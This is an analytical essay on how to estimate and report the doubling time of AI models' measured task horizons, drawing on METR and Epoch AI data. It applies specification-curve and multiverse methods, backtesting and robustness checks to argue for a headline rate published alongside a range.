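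The September date for GPT-6 Astra is approximate. OpenAI had released the model before Google's Gemini 4 Argon appeared that month. The trend since 2024 has the smallest average miss for any release date before November. If we used the date of METR's update, 20 November, the trend since 2023 would have the smallest, because it predicts 36 hours for that day, compared with 90 for the trend since 2024. The release date is the better choice because METR fitted the trends to release dates.

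Measurement error is a bigger problem. All six predictions for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview fall within the models' 95% intervals. Mythos Preview's interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Both models also come from Anthropic and attempted the same tasks, so a few tasks that suit Claude models could have raised both scores. The four results therefore count as fewer than four independent tests.

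METR warns that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which makes the backtest less fair to slow trends. Metavert notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR could therefore give only a lower limit of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which the table treats as an exact value. A lower limit can show that a prediction was too low but not that it was too high, so this one would not have contradicted a trend that predicted 60 hours.

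GPT-6 Astra provides the only test well above that limit, but it was measured on different tasks. The earlier move from TH1 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If TH2 also gives horizons 55% longer than TH1.1 does, GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours would be about 26 hours on TH1.1's scale. That is much closer to the 23.6 hours predicted by the trend since 2023 than to the 48.1 hours predicted by the trend since 2024. To settle which trend predicted better, METR would need to test several older models on TH2 and refit the old trends to those scores.

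The shorter window also predicted better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. From the November 2025 record of 154, the growth rate fitted to record-setting models since GPT-4 gives a score of about 167 a year later, and Epoch AI's faster rate for the period after April 2024 gives about 170. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, so both predictions were too low. But they differ by less than three points, and Epoch AI changed its method during the year.

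### The best window can change

Suppose someone in November 2023 had access to the TH1 measurements that METR made later. From GPT-2 to that month's version of GPT-4, the record horizon had doubled about every 215 days. Between the two 2023 versions of GPT-4, it had grown at a rate that would double it every 353 days. Extrapolating to o1's release in December 2024 gives 31 minutes from the longer period and 19 minutes from the shorter one. The measured horizon was 39 minutes, so the longer period gave the better prediction in this case.

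The short window did worse than longer ones in 2024 because it covered a slow period just before growth picked up. Short windows did well in 2025 and 2026 because the faster growth continued. A window does well in a backtest when its growth rate happens to match that of the period that follows, and growth has changed pace only once or twice, which gives us little to learn from.

Another change may already be under way. Mowshowitz notes that METR found the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled since October 2025. If other developers sped up as well, a trend fitted to models released since 2024 would soon be too slow, because most of those models came out before the change. Time horizons don't yet show a speedup, since GPT-6 Astra came in slightly below the trend since 2024.

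Time horizons could also stop being a useful measure. Cotra points out that people can rarely split a one-hour debugging task between several workers, but they routinely divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects consist of tasks lasting a few weeks or less, an AI system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length. Its measured horizon could then jump in a way past trends don't predict. Cotra thinks splitting up projects probably won't fully work, because doing it well requires understanding the whole project. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a team instead of one person.

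### Do these trends predict real work?

A trend that predicts METR's next measurement well can still be a poor guide to what AI does in a workplace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. For the same models, horizons converted from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's.

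A constant 33-fold gap would not affect the growth rate. It would mean that internal work was about five doublings behind, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that is right, METR's growth rate doesn't apply to real work, and a better choice of models cannot fix that. Five months is a short period, though, and Naam discusses possible objections, including that some internal tasks may be impossible.

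Part of the gap probably comes from converting ECI scores into time horizons. If 50% horizons are still four to six times as long as 80% horizons, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, far above the working week that METR measured for GPT-6 Astra. Unless the best model in September was well ahead of GPT-6 Astra, the converted horizons were too long even for METR's own tasks.

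## How should a growth rate be estimated and reported?

An analyst can settle most of the choices behind a growth rate before fitting a line, then show how much the remaining choices affect the result. Testing trends on later models helps with the start date, but it is a slow way to choose between rules for including models, because the trends from the defensible rules that give the fastest and slowest growth take about two and a half years to differ by one doubling. It is more practical to write down the question and the rules, fit every version that answers the question, and publish one headline rate with the range of results. For TH1 models since March 2023, this gives a headline doubling time of 173 days and a range of 155 to 187 days.

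### Writing the rules first

The question comes first because it settles several of the other choices. Suppose that it is how fast the best released model is improving, whichever laboratory made it. The analyst should then use record-setters or a close substitute, include all laboratories and date models by release. The written rules should cover four points:

- **Inclusion.** For example, a model counts if it scored strictly higher than every earlier model in the table.
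- **Window.** The analyst fixes the start date and updates the fit on set dates, such as the end of each quarter. A surprising release then can't decide when the series ends.
- **Dates.** Each model carries the release date of the version that the evaluator tested.
- **Missing models.** The analyst lists well-known models that have no score, then repeats the fit with each of them tied with the record on its release date. If the rate barely moves, the gap is harmless.

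Some scores are known only as a lower limit, such as 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Entering that limit as an exact value pulls the fitted line down if the true horizon was longer. Statistical methods for censored data avoid this by penalizing a line much more for predicting eight hours than for predicting 30.

Rules written after the scores are known give weaker protection. Analysts who follow this subject already know that time horizons stalled in early 2024, so one who now starts a series in January 2024 can roughly predict the result. The protection is strongest for models that don't exist yet, which is a reason to publish dated rules and apply them unchanged to the next few updates.

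If several valid analyses lead to different conclusions, a researcher who fixes a single analysis in advance has blindly committed to one of those conclusions. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) points out this drawback and suggests committing in advance to the whole set of valid analyses.

### Fitting every defensible version

Social scientists have two closely related methods for doing this. One, multiverse analysis, repeats a study's analysis for every combination of reasonable choices and shows all the results. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discusses the original example, which re-analysed a study of women's fertility and political attitudes in 120 to 210 ways. Gelman, who helped introduce the method, saw it mainly as a way to criticize a published result by showing what else the researchers could have found.

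Specification curve analysis is more formal. Simonsohn and colleagues illustrate it with a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified five decisions in the original analysis, such as which storms to leave out, and listed the reasonable options for each. Combining these options gave 1,728 specifications, whose estimates of the effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were positive, but only 37 specifications supported the original finding.

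The results go on a two-part chart. The upper part shows the estimates in order of size, and marks below each estimate show which choices produced it. The reader can immediately see whether all the high estimates share one choice. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, the method differs from multiverse analysis in using this chart and statistical tests.

A specification belongs on the chart if it fits the question, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. For example, fitting time horizons with natural logarithms duplicates fitting them with base-2 logarithms, because both give the same doubling time.

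The statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a similar set of results. For the hurricanes, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms many times, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset.

Such a test would suit claims that growth has sped up, though it isn't needed to show that AI has improved. An analyst could simulate many series with constant growth, run every specification on each, and count how often at least as many specifications show a speed-up as in the real data. Ho and colleagues ran simulations like this for a single method of searching for a break.

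### The doubling times in one table

The table shows the main TH1 results. Every series ends in November 2025. All the results come from earlier calculations except the 90% quantile, a method explained below.

| Question | Models in the fit | Start | Dates | Laboratories | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best model** | Record-setters | March 2023 | Epoch AI's | All | 173 days |
| **Best model** | Record-setters | March 2023 | METR's | All | 166 days |
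| **Best model** | Daily maximum | March 2023 | Epoch AI's | All | 173 days |
| **Best model** | Daily interpolated maximum | March 2023 | Epoch AI's | All | 181 days |
| **Best model** | Named releases | March 2023 | Epoch AI's | Three | 168 days |
| **Best model** | Three best at release | March 2023 | Epoch AI's | All | 155 days |
| **Best model** | All except GPT-3.5, 90% quantile | March 2023 | Epoch AI's | All | 187 days |
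| Best model, recent | Record-setters | June 2024 | Epoch AI's | All | 140 days |
| Best model, recent | Record-setters | February 2025 | Epoch AI's | All | 150 days |
| Best model, long run | Record-setters | 2019 | Epoch AI's | All | 188 days |
| Best model, long run | Record-setters | 2019 | METR's | All | 196 days |
| Typical model | All except GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | Epoch AI's | All | 158 days |
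| Typical model | All, GPT-3.5 dated September 2023 | March 2023 | Epoch AI's | All | 143 days |
| Typical model | All, separate level for each laboratory | February 2024 | Epoch AI's | All | 132 days |
| One group | All | February 2024 | Epoch AI's | OpenAI | 129 days |
| One group | All | February 2024 | Epoch AI's | Anthropic | 133 days |
| One group | All | June 2024 | Epoch AI's | Chinese | 113 days |
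| Laboratory progress | Record-setters, GPT-4 dated by end of training | March 2023 | Mixed | All | 203 days |

The seven rows in bold are estimates for the same question. Their doubling times range from 155 to 187 days, which means 15-fold to 26-fold growth over two years. Across the whole table, doubling times range from 113 to 203 days, or 12-fold to 88-fold growth over two years, but most of this wider range comes from rows that address different questions. For example, Chinese models can catch up quickly from a low level while the record rises more slowly.

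Rohrer and colleagues describe the same problem in political science. A published multiverse analysis had found that results varied widely across models. A critic then specified one clear question, and many of the models were no longer justified. Those models had produced much of the variation.

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) describes how to sort analysis options before running any of them. Some options are equivalent, so the choice between them is arbitrary. For example, an analyst can date Claude 3 Opus to either 29 February or 4 March 2024.

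Other options are clearly worse than the alternative and should be left out of a range of defensible estimates. The 143-day row mistakenly uses the date of a later substitute for GPT-3.5, and the 203-day row mistakenly combines one training date with 12 release dates.

The hardest cases are those where nobody knows whether two options are equivalent, and Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend treating these as exploratory. Fitting the three best models at each release is one such case, because it reduces the effect of lucky records but depends on which near-frontier models METR tested during the 2024 stall. The start date is another, because if growth changed speed in 2024, a series starting in March 2023 and one starting in June 2024 measure different things. The table therefore reports them separately.

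### Why the spread is not a confidence interval

The range from 155 to 187 days shows what other analysts could reasonably have reported from the same scores, and it would be wider or narrower if someone had listed different rules. It is not a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a procedure designed to capture the true value 95% of the time.

Counting how many rows give the same result doesn't show which result is most likely either. Two of the seven, the record-setter fit and the daily maximum, give 173 days, but they use the same 13 models, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Rohrer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most common result to be the most likely one. As an alternative, they describe treating every result from a justified specification as possible, without assigning it a probability.

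All seven specifications include GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so an error in either model's score could shift all seven estimates together. Varying GPT-4's horizon across its published interval gives record-setter estimates from 153 to 191 days, a wider range than the one across the seven specifications. METR's interval for the random choice of tasks is wider still, at 129 to 211 days. A report should give both the spread across specifications and the interval for task choice, since neither accounts for the uncertainty measured by the other.

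The seven estimates are also not equally plausible. The record-setter rule matches the question most directly. The 155-day estimate depends heavily on a few low scores in early 2024, and the 187-day estimate is based on only two models. These observations, rather than the number of estimates near the middle, are reasons to trust the middle of the range more than its ends.

### Checks that catch particular faults

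Further checks test whether a result depends on one weak point. The last column covers METR's January and March 2026 publications and Epoch AI's two studies of acceleration.

| Check | What it catches | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out one model | One score or date drives the result | Epoch AI, to compare curves |
| Leave out one laboratory | One firm's releases drive the result | Neither |
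| Reselect record-setters in each bootstrap sample | Luck in which models set records | Epoch AI, for the ECI |
| Weight by time | Months with many releases count too much | Epoch AI |
| Fit a high quantile | Weak models pull the line down | Neither |
| Keep a fixed panel of models | A new list of models looks like a change in growth | METR, for its change of software |
| Test on later releases | A curve follows noise in old data | Epoch AI |

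Dropping GPT-4 from the 13 record-setting models shortens the estimated doubling time from 173 to 152 days, and dropping Claude Opus 4.5 lengthens it to 181. Dropping any one of the other 11 changes the estimate by less than two days, so a reader who doubts it needs to examine only the scores of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI uses a version of this check to decide which curves fit best. It drops each observation in turn, or each block of 10% of the days in a daily series, and keeps any curve that fits better than the overall best curve in at least 5% of these runs. In its March note, METR leaves out one family of tasks at a time, which tests the success curve for each model but not the trend across models.

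Leaving out Anthropic's or xAI's models changes the record-setter estimate of the doubling time by at most ten days. Leaving out OpenAI's gives a doubling time of 132 days, but the series then starts in February 2024. The fair comparison is with the pooled record over roughly the same period, which doubled every 140 days. An analyst who leaves out one laboratory should always compare series that cover the same period.

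Epoch AI reselected the record-setting models in each of 2,000 samples. In about 80% of the samples, two joined lines scored better than a single line on BIC, the stricter of its two measures.

Combining this with METR's bootstrap, which redraws tasks, would test more directly for records set by luck. For each redrawn set of tasks, METR could recalculate every model's horizon, see which models would have set records, and fit the line to those. If the average rate across these samples is faster than the original estimate, the difference roughly measures how much luck inflated the original.

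Epoch AI's two daily series weight by time. Their TH1 results, 173 and 181 days, suggest that the timing of releases has only a modest effect on the estimate.

**Fitting a high quantile.** Ordinary least squares puts a line through the middle of the points. Quantile regression can put it near the top instead, so that the analyst can include every model without letting the weak ones set the level. The line minimizes the sum of

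q × (distance) for points above it, and (1 − q) × (distance) for points below it

With q = 0.9, a point above the line adds nine times as much to the loss as one equally far below it. The line therefore rises until only about a tenth of the models lie above it.

A new calculation for the 30 TH1 models since March 2023, excluding GPT-3.5, gives a doubling time of 187 days. Removing Alibaba's two weak Qwen models does not change this result, but it raises the ordinary all-model estimate from 158 days to 171. But with so few models, the result can depend heavily on one of them. The line passes exactly through GPT-4 and GPT-5, and removing GPT-4 reduces the doubling time to 160 days. The choice of quantile also matters, since q = 0.8 gives 167 days. The method would work better on the ECI, which covers many more models.

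When an evaluator changes its tasks, comparing a fixed panel of models on the old and new tasks separates the effect of the new tasks from the effect of changing the model list. For example, seven models were scored on both TH1 and TH1.1.

Evaluators can test a panel of models only while those models are still available. Before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 and o1-preview, METR ran them on the new tasks using its old software. Early models have the most leverage on the trend and are the first to be withdrawn, so evaluators should test them on new tasks as soon as those tasks are ready.

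**Testing on later releases.** Epoch AI set a good example by choosing its main test, the average error over the next six months, before comparing the curves. An analyst who chose afterwards could pick whichever of several time periods favoured a preferred curve.

### Objections to the procedure

Running many specifications can hide a good estimate among bad ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad show that a few decisions are enough for this to happen. Five decisions with two options each produce 32 specifications. If one option is better in every case, only one specification, about 3% of the total, makes the right choice throughout. With three options each, the share falls to 0.4%. The median of all the results is then a poor guide to the best estimate, but the number of specifications makes it look authoritative.

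This is a strong argument against combining every option mechanically, but a much weaker one against seven specifications chosen for a single question, each with a stated reason. Analysts will still disagree about what belongs on the list, but publishing it at least shows where they differ. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams who ran specification curves on the same data about teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small, and the other found a substantial harmful link between social media and girls' well-being.

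A fixed rule can also become outdated. A rule written in 2023 would have left it unclear how to treat Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, and no rule can fix a task set that has become too easy. The analyst should therefore be free to change the rules, but should announce the change before seeing the next scores and report the old and new versions side by side for a while. Epoch AI handled a smaller change this way. After a suggestion about how to join its two trend lines, it changed the method and reported that the slopes shifted by about 0.1 points a year and the break date by one day.

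The third difficulty is that readers want one number. Policymakers and journalists can't do much with 18 doubling times, and Rohrer and colleagues note that a mass of results may confuse readers more than it informs them. They suggest that a researcher can choose one sensible main analysis and put the rest in a supplement. For the main analysis, the researcher should choose in advance the specification that best suits the question. An average of all the specifications is a poor substitute because adding more versions of one rule would change the average.

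### What to publish

For the TH1 example, a complete statement might read:

> From March 2023 to November 2025, the longest 50% time horizon of any released model doubled about every 173 days on METR's TH1 software tasks. This estimate uses 13 record-setting models from all laboratories, ordered by release date. Other defensible rules for choosing models give 155 to 187 days, and the 95% interval from the random choice of tasks is about 129 to 211 days. On METR's revised tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days.

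The last sentence is necessary because the revised tasks give a rate outside the range of 155 to 187 days. The interval is approximate because METR calculated it for its own 165-day estimate, which uses nearly the same models with slightly different dates. A forecaster should add the rate for a recent window, also chosen in advance, since rates from recent windows predicted 2025 and 2026 better.

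A supplement should list every model with its date and score, any well-known models that are missing, and the results of all the specifications. METR and Epoch AI already publish enough data for outsiders to try other rules. Nguyen and Fithian also recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, which show whether longer tasks are harder for AI across the range in question.
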